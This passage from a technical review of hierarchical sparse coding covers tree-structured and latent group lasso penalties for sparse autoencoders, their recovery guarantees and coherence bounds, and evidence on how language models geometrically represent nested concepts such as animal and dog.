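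The guarantee concerns which coefficients are nonzero and does little to constrain their size. Suppose the atoms are perpendicular, animal has a score of 0.01, dog has a score of 3, and λ is 1. The solution is 0.005 for animal and 1 for dog. Activation coverage would count this as a case where the parent fires with its child, but 0.005 is too small to conclude that the text is about an animal. A test of the hierarchy therefore also needs to check the size of the parent's coefficient.

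### The proximal step, from the leaves up

When the atoms are perpendicular, the proximal step solves the whole problem. Suppose the scores are 3 for animal, 2 for dog and 0.5 for wolf, with λ = 1 and unit weights. We start with the leaves, where soft-thresholding reduces dog from 2 to 1 and wolf from 0.5 to 0, giving (3, 1, 0). The root group contains all three coefficients and now has length √10 ≈ 3.16, so we multiply each coefficient by 1 − 1/3.16 ≈ 0.68 and get (2.05, 0.68, 0).

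This procedure is exact. Each group removes a piece from the vector of scores, and the solution is optimal if every group meets one of two conditions. Either the group's final coefficients are all zero and the piece it removed has length at most λw_g, or the piece has length exactly λw_g and points in the same direction as the group's final coefficients. The leaf steps meet these conditions. The root step then multiplies all the coefficients by the same number, which doesn't change any direction within the group, so the conditions for the leaves still hold.

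Applying the root step before the leaf steps gives the wrong solution. The root step produces (2.18, 1.45, 0.36), and the leaf steps turn this into (2.18, 0.45, 0). This changes the ratio of dog to animal, so the vector that the root step subtracted no longer points in the right direction. The sum of error and penalty is 4.34, compared with 4.29 for the correct solution.

This also explains why one pass isn't enough when dog has two parents. Suppose we add pet as a second parent, with a score of 1. After the leaf steps, processing the pet group first gives dog a final value of 0.20, while processing the animal group first gives 0.12. Neither group contains the other, so each step changes the ratios that the other depends on. Finding the exact solution requires alternating between the two groups until the values settle.

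Jenatton and colleagues prove the one-pass result for the Euclidean norm and for the largest absolute value, and they give a counterexample for the norms in between. The Euclidean version is fast because each step only multiplies a group by a single number. One sweep up the tree computes these multipliers, and one sweep down multiplies each coefficient by its own multiplier and those of its ancestors. The number of operations is proportional to the number of coefficients, however deep the tree is.

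On a single processor core, the step took about 0.013 seconds for 262,144 coefficients, roughly seven to eight times as long as thresholding without a tree. At that rate, one step on 73,728 coefficients for each of 500 million tokens (the scale of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained) would take one core about three weeks. Parallel hardware should make this manageable. An SAE encoder like the one Zhu and colleagues describe needs only one step per token.

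The example also shows how a concept's threshold depends on its ancestors. When animal has a score of 3, dog becomes active if its score exceeds 1. When animal has a score of zero, dog needs a score above 2, because the leaf step and the root step each subtract 1. With unit weights, a concept at level k of the tree needs a score above kλ if all other scores are zero.

A penalty that adds λ for every group with at least one non-zero coefficient avoids this shrinkage. It is an L0 penalty that also counts the ancestors of every active concept. It isn't convex, but for perpendicular atoms a similar pass from the leaves up still finds the best solution. A concept's gain is half its squared score, minus λ, plus the gains of any children that are kept, and the method discards any subtree whose total gain is negative. In the example, dog gains 2 − 1 = 1 and wolf would lose 0.875, so the result is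 (3, 2, 0), with no shrinkage. JumpReLU and TopK encoders are based on L0-type penalties, so this penalty is the closer tree analogue for most current SAEs.

### The gap for non-negative codes

If the scores are 0 for animal, 3 for dog and 0 for wolf, the leaf step reduces dog to 2 and the root step reduces it to 1. Animal stays at 0, so dog is active without its parent.

With signed coefficients this is harmless, because a score of exactly zero almost never occurs. Non-negative codes, which most SAEs produce, are different. Jenatton and colleagues prove that requiring non-negative coefficients is equivalent to replacing all negative scores with zero and then carrying out the ordinary step. Every negative score for animal therefore leads to the same violation. With a score of −0.4, for example, the signed solution is −0.20 for animal and 1.02 for dog, while the non-negative solution is 0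 and 1. (The signed solution obeys the rule only formally, since a negative amount of "animal" is hardly what the hierarchy meant.)

How often this happens depends on the dictionary. In the full problem, whether animal becomes active depends on the part of the activation that the rest of the code leaves unexplained. Shrinkage leaves some of dog's direction unexplained. If the atoms for animal and dog have a positive cosine, this remainder raises animal's score and the rule tends to hold. If the two atoms are perpendicular and the activation has only symmetric noise along animal's atom, animal's score will be negative about half the time.

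### Deep concepts under the two penalties

The latent group lasso with ancestor groups allows the same supports as the tree penalty but shrinks the coefficients differently. In Yan and Bien's exact solutions for one parent and one child, here animal and dog, the tree penalty shrinks dog's coefficient twice and the latent penalty shrinks it once. With weights of 1 for {animal} and √2 for {animal, dog}, the latent penalty soft-thresholds the two scores separately if animal's score is larger, and otherwise shrinks them as one group with threshold √2λ. For scores of 1 for animal and 3 for dog, with λ = 1, both penalties give 0.55 for animal, but the tree penalty gives 1.11 for dog and the latent penalty 1.66.

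The difference grows with depth. Consider the chain animal, pet, dog, poodle, each the parent of the next, and suppose all four have a score of 3. With λ = 1, unit weights for the tree penalty, and weights of √k for a latent group of k concepts, the results are:

| | Animal | Pet | Dog | Poodle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree penalty | 2.29 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| Latent penalty | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

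The evidence for the four concepts is identical, but the tree penalty makes animal almost three times as strong as poodle. Yan and Bien prove a bound for chains in which the true coefficients are equal down to some level and zero below it. If λ is large enough to suppress the noise, then for two active concepts h levels apart, the ratio of the lower coefficient to the higher one is, with high probability, at most the ratio of their scores multiplied by

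exp(−λh / L)

where L is the length of the vector of scores for the active concepts below the higher one. Under the latent penalty, for a suitable range of λ, the ratio of the coefficients stays above a fixed fraction of the ratio of the scores, whatever the distance.

Heavier shrinkage at depth is not always a disadvantage. Yan and Bien compared the penalties by estimating covariance matrices whose entries are zero beyond a certain distance from the diagonal. The diagonals form a chain, because each one may be non-zero only if the ones closer to the centre are. With 500 variables, 50 samples and the best λ for each method, the penalty with descendant groups had the lowest error at every band width when the entries declined steadily away from the centre. When they declined in steps, its error was slightly lower for bands narrower than 200 and higher for wider ones.

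These results suggest that the tree penalty suits hierarchies in which coefficients are smaller than their parents, as wavelet coefficients for fine detail often are. But there is no obvious reason why "poodle" should contribute less to an activation than "animal", so if the strengths matter, the latent penalty or a tree penalty with smaller weights at deeper levels seems safer.

The latent penalty is harder to compute, however. Yan and Bien found an exact method for chains, which cuts the chain into stretches and thresholds each stretch as a group, but they knew of no exact method for trees. *A first-order optimization algorithm for statistical learning with hierarchical sparsity structure* presents an iterative method for general graphs. The method updates the groups in parallel, and its error shrinks at least geometrically if the step size is small enough. Even at that rate, it takes many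 iterations, whereas the tree penalty needs only one pass.

### Dictionaries learned on a tree

Jenatton and colleagues first tested the tree penalty with fixed atoms, by removing noise from 12 standard photographs. The atoms were wavelets, which have a natural tree structure. At a medium noise level and with the simplest wavelets, the average signal-to-noise ratio was 26.4 decibels with the tree penalty and 25.3 with either L1 or the tree penalty that counts groups. A gain of one decibel means about 20% less squared error. The improvement over L1 shows that the tree structure helped, and the improvement over counting groups, which doesn't shrink the coefficients, shows that shrinkage helped too.

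They then learned the atoms as well, alternating between updates of the codes and updates of the dictionary. The user chooses only the shape of the tree, and training determines which atom ends up at which node. Jenatton and colleagues regard this as an advantage over regression, where one rarely knows a good hierarchy for the variables in advance: learned atoms will organise themselves to fit the tree. But this also makes the resulting tree weak evidence about the data, because training would fill the chosen shape whether or not the data contained a hierarchy. (In *Tree SAE*, by contrast, features can move to a different parent during training.)

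The main experiment used 100,000 image patches of 8 × 8 pixels, half for training and a quarter each for validation and testing. The task was to fill in missing pixels at known positions in the test patches. Jenatton and colleagues tried 21 tree shapes with three or four levels and up to 401 atoms, and for each shape they also trained an unstructured dictionary of the same size. They used the validation patches to choose the shape and λ, and repeated everything four times. The table gives the mean squared error multiplied by 100.

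| Missing pixels | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured dictionary | 19.3 | 26.8 | 36.7 | 50.6 | 72.1 |
| Tree-structured dictionary | 18.6 | 25.7 | 35.0 | 48.0 | 65.9 |

The tree reduced the error by about 4% when half the pixels were missing and by about 9% when 90% were missing. This fits the expectation that a prior should matter more when fewer pixels are observed. With 90% of pixels missing, the tree beat the unstructured dictionary for all 13 of the three-level shapes, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of shape. Jenatton and colleagues also learned a five-level tree of 151 atoms on larger patches of 16 × 16 pixels, in which the atoms near the root often showed broad, smooth patterns and those near the leaves fine detail.

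Activations are seldom missing 90% of their entries, so the small gain with fewer missing entries is probably more relevant for language models. The experiment also measures only reconstruction. Nobody knows the true atoms of natural images, so it could not check whether the learned tree was correct.

The experiments on text come closer to concepts. Jenatton and colleagues represented each document by its word frequencies and required atoms and codes to be non-negative, so that each atom is a topic, meaning a distribution over words. On 1,714 papers from the NIPS machine learning conference, a tree of 13 topics had common function words at the root and subjects such as neuroscience, optimisation and learning theory further down. They chose λ by hand and judged the result by eye. They point out that, because the codes are non-negative, the penalty did not guarantee that a document with a specific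 topic also had the topics above it.

A second text experiment measured how accurately 1,425 postings from two online discussion groups, one on atheism and one on religion, could be told apart using only each posting's topic code. Over ten random splits, the tree-structured and unstructured dictionaries performed about equally well, and both did better than standard topic models and principal component analysis. A classifier that used all 13,312 words directly did better than any of them, with 90.9% accuracy. Since the tree did not improve accuracy here, the case for it rests on the claim that a topic tree is easier to interpret, which Jenatton and colleagues did not test.

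Yogatama, Faruqui and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Word Representations with Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, found larger gains on word meanings. Their input recorded how much more often each pair of words occurs close together than chance would predict, in a news corpus of 370 million words. They gave each word a code of 52 coefficients, arranged in four trees of 13, and compared it with ordinary L1 sparse coding of the same size:

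| | L1 sparse coding | Tree penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human similarity ratings (correlation) | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Grammatical analogies (% correct) | 11.8 | 24.4 |
| Analogies of meaning (% correct) | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Sentence completion (% correct) | 25.1 | 28.9 |

With 520 coefficients, the tree penalty also did better on every task. Some of the difference may come from stronger shrinkage, because the experiments used λ = 0.1 throughout and the same λ shrinks codes more under the tree penalty. Skip-gram, a widely used method without sparsity, was better on both kinds of analogy at the smaller size but worse on the other two tasks.

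The shape of the tree also mattered, since binary trees worked less well in preliminary tests. Yogatama and colleagues took their motivation from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that files "professor" under "academic". They did not check whether the learned trees agree with WordNet, and they describe their method as still several steps away from producing such a hierarchy.

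## What the recovery guarantees require

Statisticians have proved when a structured penalty finds the true code, but mostly for an easier problem than an SAE faces: one already has the right dictionary and the right groups, and only the code is missing. Most of the theorems come from regression and assume

x = Dz* + noise

where x holds n observations of a response, each of the p columns of D holds n measurements of one variable, and z* holds the true coefficients.

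### When the latent group lasso picks the right groups

Obozinski and colleagues study what happens as n grows while p stays fixed. They divide the squared error by n and let λ shrink to zero more slowly than 1/√n, so that the penalty eventually outweighs the noise but not the signal. They also require the Gram matrix Σ = DᵀD/n to be invertible. Its entries are the inner products between pairs of columns of D, divided by n, and it is invertible only if no column is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, two different codes could produce the same signal.

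The theorem then turns on a condition for every group g outside the true weak group-support. Let J be the set of all coefficients that belong to groups in the weak group-support, and let α be the contribution of each unit of coefficient to the penalty, as in the dual formula. The two versions of the condition are

C1: ‖Σ_gJ (Σ_JJ)⁻¹ α_J‖ ≤ w_g

C2: ‖Σ_gJ (Σ_JJ)⁻¹ α_J‖ < w_g

where Σ_gJ is the part of the Gram matrix with rows from g and columns from J. The left side measures a side effect of shrinkage. Because the penalty shrinks the active coefficients, part of the signal remains unexplained, and the inner products of this remainder with the active columns are λα_J. Multiplying by Σ_gJ (Σ_JJ)⁻¹ converts them into inner products with the columns of g. If the result is longer than λw_g, bringing in g lowers the sum of error and penalty, so a false group enters. More data cannot prevent this,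 since both sides shrink in proportion to λ.

If C2 holds, the probability of selecting any group outside the weak group-support goes to zero as n grows. C1 is necessary for this. Finding all the true groups also requires that every coefficient in J be truly non-zero. The selected groups then include the whole strong group-support and nothing outside the weak one, so if the two coincide, the method finds exactly the right groups. Obozinski and colleagues give an example where this extra assumption fails and the method misses a true group with probability one.

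Uncorrelated columns are ideal for the lasso and for disjoint groups because they make the left side of C2 zero. When groups overlap, a group outside the support can share active coefficients with a group inside it. With uncorrelated columns, the left side then equals the length of α over the shared coefficients.

Suppose the groups {animal, dog} and {animal, wolf} both have weight 1, and in a text about a dog, animal has value 3 and dog has value 1. Then α is 0.95 for animal and 0.32 for dog. Because {animal, wolf} contains animal, the left side of C2 for that group is already 0.95, against a limit of 1. C2 holds, but wolf's own score only has to reach 0.32λ to activate the group, compared with λ if animal were inactive. With finite data, noise can easily push the score that high. Obozinski and colleagues conclude that ruling out a group with a large overlap may take very large amounts of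 data. A concept hierarchy creates such overlaps by design, since all the species share "animal".

*Theoretical Properties of the Overlapping Groups Lasso* (Percival, 2011) proves a selection result for a version of the penalty whose weights depend on the data. The result requires a unique best decomposition for the true code and every code near it, which rules out nested groups such as ancestor groups. Obozinski and colleagues' theorem doesn't need uniqueness and allows the unequal weights that nested groups require, so it is more useful for hierarchies.

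### How many observations the structure saves

A limit with infinite data gives no indication of how much data is enough. For disjoint groups, Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, describe a code by the number g of groups that cover its support and the total number k of coefficients in those groups. With m groups in all, the squared error of the group lasso's coefficients is at most of the order of

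(k + g ln m) / n

The corresponding bound for the lasso is s ln p / n, where s is the number of non-zero coefficients. It includes a factor of ln p for every non-zero coefficient, because each must be located among p candidates, whereas the group lasso bound includes ln m only once per group.

In one of their simulations, 16 of 128 groups of four were active, so 64 of the 512 coefficients were non-zero. Ignoring constants, the numerators are 142 for the group lasso and 399 for the lasso. With 192 random measurements, the error was 0.04 times the length of the true code for the group lasso and 0.34 times for the lasso.

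The condition on D is also milder than C2. Huang and Zhang require only that the columns in any small collection of groups are close enough to independent. They bound the error of the coefficients but do not guarantee recovery of the support. They also warn that the method may do badly when group sizes are uneven and the signal lies in small groups, and that adjusting the weights does not solve this. This matters for hierarchies because general concepts have small ancestor groups and specific concepts have large ones.

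*The non-overlapping statistical approximation to overlapping group lasso* (2022) extends this kind of bound to the overlapping group lasso. The error then also depends on the overlap degree, the largest number of groups that share one coefficient. With descendant groups on a tree, this is the number of levels, so the guarantee weakens as the hierarchy gets deeper.

For the latent group lasso with equal weights, Percival bounds the error of the reconstructed signal:

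‖D(ẑ − z*)‖² / n ≤ (64σ² / κ²n) · (B + A√B ln M)

Here ẑ is the estimated code, σ² the noise variance, B the size of the largest group, M the number of groups and A a constant above 8. κ measures how much the signal must change when the code changes mainly within a few groups. Both factors get worse as one adds groups, so adding every plausible group as a precaution weakens the guarantee. If the Gram matrix has smallest eigenvalue ρ > 0 and the overlap degree is h, one can take κ² = ρ/(Mh), but the bound then grows in proportion to Mh. Making every subset of the variables a group raises the last factor to order p^(3/2). With about as many groups as variables and a fixed maximum group size, that factor is only of order ln p.

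Percival's simulations suggest that overlap between groups often increases the error only moderately. With 512 variables in groups of eight consecutive variables, the error rose as the overlap between neighbouring groups grew to three variables. It fell at four, when every second group became redundant, and at larger overlaps it was no higher than at three.

Maurer and Pontil (2011), in *Structured Sparsity and Generalization*, find a still weaker dependence on the number of groups. They bound the gap between a linear predictor's average loss on its training data and on new data. For both penalties the main term is proportional to

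(2 + √(ln M)) / √n

provided the measurements in each group have length at most one. Going from a thousand groups to a million raises this by only 24%. But the result concerns prediction, not the support.

Tree structure can save even more observations than disjoint groups do. In compressed sensing, the observations are random weighted sums of the coefficients, and one wants as few of them as possible. Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, show that the number required depends on the logarithm of the number of supports that the model allows. For codes with K non-zeros it is proportional to

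ln(2 × number of supports) + K ln(12/δ) + t

where δ is the permitted relative distortion of squared lengths and the probability of failure is at most e^(−t). For K = 20 and p = 65,536, there are about e^179 possible supports without structure. If the variables form a binary tree and every active variable must have an active parent, there are at most e^31. With δ = 0.1 and t left out, the sum falls from 276 to 127. In general, the requirement changes from the order of K ln(p/K) to the order of K, which no longer depends on the size of the dictionary.

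Concept trees branch more widely than binary trees, which reduces the saving. With a hundred children per concept, the same kind of count gives up to e^102 supports. The guarantee applies to a greedy algorithm that repeatedly projects the code onto the best subtree, not to the tree-structured group lasso. Baraniuk and colleagues tested the algorithm on piecewise cubic signals with 1,024 coefficients. Without noise, it needed about 3.5K measurements for near-perfect recovery, compared with 4.5K for L1 minimisation and 5K for the same greedy algorithm without the tree. This saving is useful but much smaller than the counts of supports might suggest.

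### One token as a regression problem

When these results are applied to a language model, the activation is the response and the atoms are the columns. The number of observations n is the width of the layer, because each entry of the activation supplies one equation for the unknown code. For Gemma-2-2B, n is 2,304 however much text one collects. The 500 million tokens in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments amount to 500 million separate regressions with the same columns, each with its own unknown code. More tokens help with learning the columns but not with decoding any single token.

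Recovery needs fewer measurements per token when several tokens share a support, as neighbouring words in a passage about a dog might. Baraniuk and colleagues treat the similar case of several microphones recording the same sound. J signals with a common support of size K need on the order of JK + K ln(p/K) measurements in total, instead of JK ln(p/K), because the support only has to be located once. SAEs decode each token separately, so they don't benefit from this reduction.

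The theorem of Obozinski and colleagues fits activations poorly. Its limit would require the layer to keep widening while the dictionary stays the same size. It also requires an invertible Gram matrix, which an overcomplete dictionary cannot have. With 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the Gram matrix has 73,728 rows but a rank of at most 2,304. Percival's simple way of finding κ fails for the same reason, since it needs the matrix's smallest eigenvalue to be positive. C2 is still useful as a diagnostic because it inverts only the part of the Gram matrix that belongs to J. Given a dictionary and a hypothetical code, one can use it to check whether shrinkage alone would activate a false group.

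Maurer and Pontil's bound is even less relevant to decoding, since "new data" would mean more entries of the same activation. It would apply to a classifier trained on many tokens with grouped features as inputs, because there the tokens are the observations.

The results of Huang and Zhang and of Baraniuk and colleagues allow more columns than observations. Huang and Zhang also allow errors with a non-zero average, which helps because the part of an activation that a dictionary cannot express is unlikely to be pure noise. However, both results require a well-conditioned dictionary, and the proofs that such dictionaries exist use random ones.

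Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a group-sparse SAE on GPT-2 Small, whose layers have width 768. The SAE has 4,096 groups of six atoms, with 20 groups active per token. For random atoms and equal groups, Huang and Zhang's requirement is on the order of k + g ln(m/g), which is about 226 here, compared with about 639 for the lasso. Both figures are below 768, but they omit constants. The version with explicit constants requires more than 3,000 dimensions even at the loosest distortion it permits. So the theory supports groups over single atoms, but it does not establish that 768 dimensions are enough.

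### The coherence bound

Nobody can practically check the conditions in these theorems for a large trained dictionary, because they involve every small collection of groups and the computation is NP-hard in general. Coherence only involves pairs. For blocks of atoms, let μ be the largest cosine between any vector in the span of one block and any vector in the span of another. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, prove that if the atoms within each block are perpendicular and of length one, and there is no noise, it is possible to recover any code with s active blocks whenever

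s < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

Their formula looks different because they divide coherence by the block size. The bound comes from comparing the scores of active and inactive blocks. Suppose the strongest active block contributes a vector of length 1. Each of the other s − 1 active blocks can lower its score by at most μ, so its score is at least 1 − (s − 1)μ. Each active block can add at most μ to an inactive block's score, for a total of at most sμ. The strongest block therefore scores higher than every inactive block if 1 − (s − 1)μ > sμ, which rearranges to the bound.

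A greedy algorithm can then repeatedly select the highest-scoring block, refit and subtract the result, without choosing a wrong block. Eldar and colleagues show that the same condition is sufficient for the convex method that minimises the sum of block lengths among all codes that reproduce x exactly.

For 65,536 random atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Mistral-7B, the cosine between two atoms has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. The largest cosine among the roughly two billion pairs is typically a little over six standard deviations, so μ is about 0.10. The bound is then 5.5, which guarantees recovery of up to five active atoms. If the same number of atoms are arranged in blocks of six, with perpendicular atoms within each block and random spans, μ rises to roughly 0.13 and the bound guarantees recovery of up to four active blocks, or 24 coefficients. Block structure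 therefore helps considerably, but the total is still small.

Dalili and Mahdavi include this condition in their model of activations. For the 20 active groups in their GPT-2 experiment, it would require μ to be below 0.026, which is impossible for a dictionary of 4,096 groups of six perpendicular atoms in 768 dimensions. Eldar and colleagues show that μ is at least √(r/n) when a dictionary consists of two complete perpendicular bases divided into blocks of r atoms. With r = 6 and n = 768, that minimum is 0.088, and the minimum for any dictionary of the experiment's shape is nearly the same. The condition therefore can't guarantee recovery of more than six active groups in such a dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi also note that the condition assumes a known dictionary, and they leave open whether their learned encoder selects the right groups.

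Hierarchies weaken the guarantee further. Suppose animal has the direction v and dog has the direction v + r, where r is perpendicular to v and of equal length. The cosine between the two atoms is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so the bound is 1.2 and recovery is guaranteed only for codes with one active atom. A structured penalty is meant to find codes in which dog is active only if animal is too. Such a code for a dog has at least two active atoms, so the guarantee does not cover it.

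One remedy is to put animal and dog into the same block. The definition of μ above uses angles between spans, as *Group Sparse Recovery via the ℓ⁰(ℓ²) Penalty* (2016) does, so similarity within a block does not count. If no two spans have a cosine above 0.10, and one first makes the atoms within each block perpendicular, as Yuan and Lin do for the group lasso, the bound again guarantees recovery of up to five active blocks. After finding the block, one can compute the original coefficients for animal and dog exactly. If there is noise, the 0.71 cosine between the two atoms doubles its variance in each coefficient, which is tolerable. However, wolf and every other species would also have to share a block with animal, so disjoint blocks would have to contain whole families, and a block can't hold more linearly independent atoms than the layer has dimensions.

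### Why worst-case bounds are pessimistic

The coherence bound has to cover the worst possible code, so it assumes that every pair of active atoms is as similar as the most similar pair in the dictionary and that all the interference adds up in the most harmful direction. Testing a particular code can give a much better result.

Let wolf have the direction v + r′, where r′ is perpendicular to both v and r and has the same length. Suppose animal and dog are active with positive coefficients. The lasso's version of C2 requires that, when each inactive atom is approximated as closely as possible by a combination of the active ones, the weights sum to less than one. For wolf, the weights are 0.71 on animal and zero on dog, so even the plain lasso keeps wolf at zero when there is no noise and λ is small. Adding more species of the same form does not change this. Similarity between parent and child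 is therefore not enough to make L1 recovery fail when the dictionary is known.

The latent group lasso can do worse on this example than using no groups, even with the correct groups, if their weights are badly chosen. With the groups {animal, dog} and {animal, wolf}, both with weight 1, the left side of C2 for the second group is 1.22 times α for animal. The condition fails whenever animal's coefficient is more than 1.41 times dog's, and wolf then becomes active without any evidence for it. Adding {animal} as a group with weight 1 and raising the weights of the pairs to √2 fixes this. The α for animal then cannot exceed 1, so the left side is at most 1.22, which is below the new limit of 1.41 for every positive code.

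Average-case theorems assume a random code rather than the worst one. *Conditioning of Random Block Subdictionaries with Applications to Block-Sparse Recovery and Regression* (2013) proves such a result for the convex block method. Its conditions are only sufficient, but they suggest that recovery succeeds for a wider range of signals and dictionaries when the blocks are small. *Improved Support Recovery Guarantees for the Group Lasso* (2017) proves that the group lasso finds the right support under a similar random model, using only coherence between and within blocks, which one can compute for a real dictionary.

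A rough calculation shows that, under the random model, a single threshold can typically recover ten times as many active atoms as the coherence bound guarantees. Suppose 50 of the 65,536 random atoms are active, chosen at random, each with strength 1. In the worst case, interference on an inactive atom is 50 × 0.10 = 5, far above the true signal. But the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so the interference has a standard deviation of √50/64 = 0.11. The largest score among the inactive atoms is then typically about 0.5, and the smallest among the active ones about 0.8, so a threshold between these values separates the two groups.

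This one-step thresholding closely resembles an SAE encoder. *On block coherence of frames* (2013) reports that its group version was, at the time, the only method with a recovery guarantee of the best possible order for non-random dictionaries. The guarantee requires both the average and the maximum coherence between blocks to be small.

Hierarchical codes violate the random model because parents and children occur together and their atoms point in similar directions, so the interference accumulates. With the directions above, dog's atom scores 1.41 on a text with animal at 2 and no dog, but only 1.21 on a text with animal at 1 and dog at 0.5, so no fixed threshold on this score can be right for both texts. A trained encoder can avoid the problem by measuring dog along r instead of its atom, which gives 0 for the first text and 0.35 for the second.

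## How language models represent nested concepts

In the last example, dog's atom was v + r, where v is animal's direction and r is perpendicular to it. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived this geometry for language models in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* and tested it on 957 categories of English words. The choice of prior depends on how far this geometry holds, because a penalty whose assumptions don't match the activations will favour the wrong codes.

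### Concept vectors at the output

Park and colleagues study only the last step of a language model. The final layer produces a context vector, and every token in the vocabulary has a fixed vector called its unembedding. A token's score is the inner product of its unembedding with the context vector, and the scores determine the token probabilities. Adding a vector ℓ to the context vector therefore changes each token's score by the inner product of ℓ with that token's unembedding.

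A vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "wolf", or of "table" against "chair". The odds between two words depend only on the difference between their scores, so ℓ_animal must have the same inner product with every animal word and a single lower value with all other words. Park and colleagues choose the origin so that the lower value is zero, and the length of ℓ_animal so that projecting any animal word onto the direction of ℓ_animal gives ℓ_animal itself.

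They measure angles after whitening, which means subtracting the average unembedding and rescaling the space until the unembeddings vary equally in all directions. In these coordinates, concepts that can vary independently should have perpendicular vectors. The difference ℓ_dog − ℓ_animal changes the odds of "dog" against other animals, which ℓ_animal must leave alone, so

ℓ_animal ⊥ ℓ_dog − ℓ_animal

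The vector for "dog" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a difference perpendicular to it, so the two vectors are not themselves perpendicular. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) restates the result as a rule that vectors from different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular. This holds only if a child concept's vector represents just its difference from the parent.

The theory also predicts that the vectors for mutually exclusive sibling categories form a simplex (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four) if the model can assign them any combination of probabilities. The edges of the simplex should be perpendicular to the parent's vector.

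### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, all those with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the remaining words onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts one for members and zero for other words, the held-out members averaged close to one for most categories and random words close to zero. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, held-out members also scored about zero. So the vectors generalise to new words only when the categories are real rather than arbitrary lists. LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results.

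They also calculated the effect of adding the direction from plant to animal to a context vector. The log-odds of animal words against plant words rise by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words change by only −0.06. However, the latter change has a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds for individual pairs of words often change by a factor of two or three. The test is also less independent than it looks, because the vectors were estimated from the full word lists and the change in log-odds is just an inner product with the same unembeddings.

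The main prediction did well. Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent's vector and the parent-to-child difference was close to zero.

### How much follows from high dimension

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this result is trivial. It reports running Park and colleagues' code on five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and on a random, untrained unembedding matrix. Both gave similar perpendicular vectors and simplices. Words for joy also scored about zero on the vector for sadness, although one would expect opposites to score below zero.

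The post's explanation is that random vectors in n dimensions have cosines of about 1/√n, which is 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, and that whitening makes unembeddings closer to perpendicular. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the parent and child vectors were unrelated and equally long, subtracting the parent from the child would give a difference whose cosine with the parent is −0.71. Park and colleagues found values far from zero when they paired children with random parents.

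In high dimensions, nested word lists are enough to make a parent category's vector nearly orthogonal to the difference between the child's vector and its own. Suppose six tokens have perpendicular unembeddings of length one. A made-up category contains the first three, a made-up subcategory contains only the first, and each category's vector is the average of its words' unembeddings. The parent's inner product with the child and the parent's squared length are then both 1/3, so the parent is exactly perpendicular to the child minus the parent. (The post uses sums instead of averages, and this relation fails for sums.) Park and colleagues give the same argument in an appendix, and their shuffled unembeddings show the effect.

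To remove it, they drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The cosine moved to about −0.2 with shuffled unembeddings but stayed near zero with the real ones. This shows that the words of a real category share a component that appears in any large sample, but it is weaker evidence for exact orthogonality. If a parent's children divide up its words and the vectors are averages, the differences between the child and parent vectors, weighted by each child's number of words, must sum to zero. The weighted average of their inner products with the parent is then zero for any data, so only the small spread of these products is informative.

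The similarity between sibling concepts is better evidence for a shared parent component than the simplices are. The vectors for mammal and bird have a substantial positive cosine in the real model, which disappears when the unembeddings are shuffled. Neither high dimension nor nesting explains this. The simplices show very little because almost any small set of vectors in 2,048 dimensions forms one.

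Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose a simpler explanation. In Wikipedia, words that are closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often, and this association declines roughly exponentially with WordNet distance. When Nava and Wyart built word vectors from this decline alone, the differences between parent and child vectors were nearly perpendicular to the parent vectors, much as in Gemma-2B, though not exactly perpendicular even without noise. The geometry is therefore real, but it could arise even if the model doesn't use it to handle categories. This is a reason for caution in dictionary learning, because words also occur together for other reasons. For example, "dog" and "leash" occur together although neither is a kind of the other.

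### Inside the network

SAEs usually decompose activations from intermediate layers, where there is less evidence. Whitening by the unembeddings only makes sense at the final layer, and Park and colleagues found that the orthogonality fails even there without whitening. We therefore can't assume that the orthogonality holds for an SAE that measures error by Euclidean distance. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) have since argued in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that the natural geometry of such representations is information geometry, which is based on the probabilities that the vectors produce.

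Nava and Wyart predicted that the main directions of variation among the words of a hierarchy would separate broad branches first (plants from animals) and finer ones later (birds from fish). They tested this on trees of 15 words. Representations from the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B matched the prediction better than shuffled words did, but much less well than the unembeddings did. The study used only one layer per model and single-name prompts such as "Animal", so other layers or prompts might give a stronger match.

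Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, found clearer signs of hierarchy in intermediate layers. They learned linear maps between the activations of child concepts, such as Osaka, and parent concepts, such as Japan, and derived a vector for each parent. They trained and tested on different branches of the hierarchy. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector with the largest inner product belonged to the right parent in 52% of cases for research topics and 93% for organisations, with places, people and organisms in between. Subtracting the original parent's vector and adding another parent's changed the model's prediction as intended in 35–67% of cases.

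Maps restricted to about 150–250 dimensions worked best, compared with the 3,000–5,000 dimensions in the models' layers. Maps trained on one domain often still identified parents in another, but interventions with them mostly failed. So the directions used to identify a parent from an activation can have little effect on what the model predicts. This also happened within a single domain. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the method identified 80% of parents, but only 12% of interventions worked.

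### Concepts that need several dimensions

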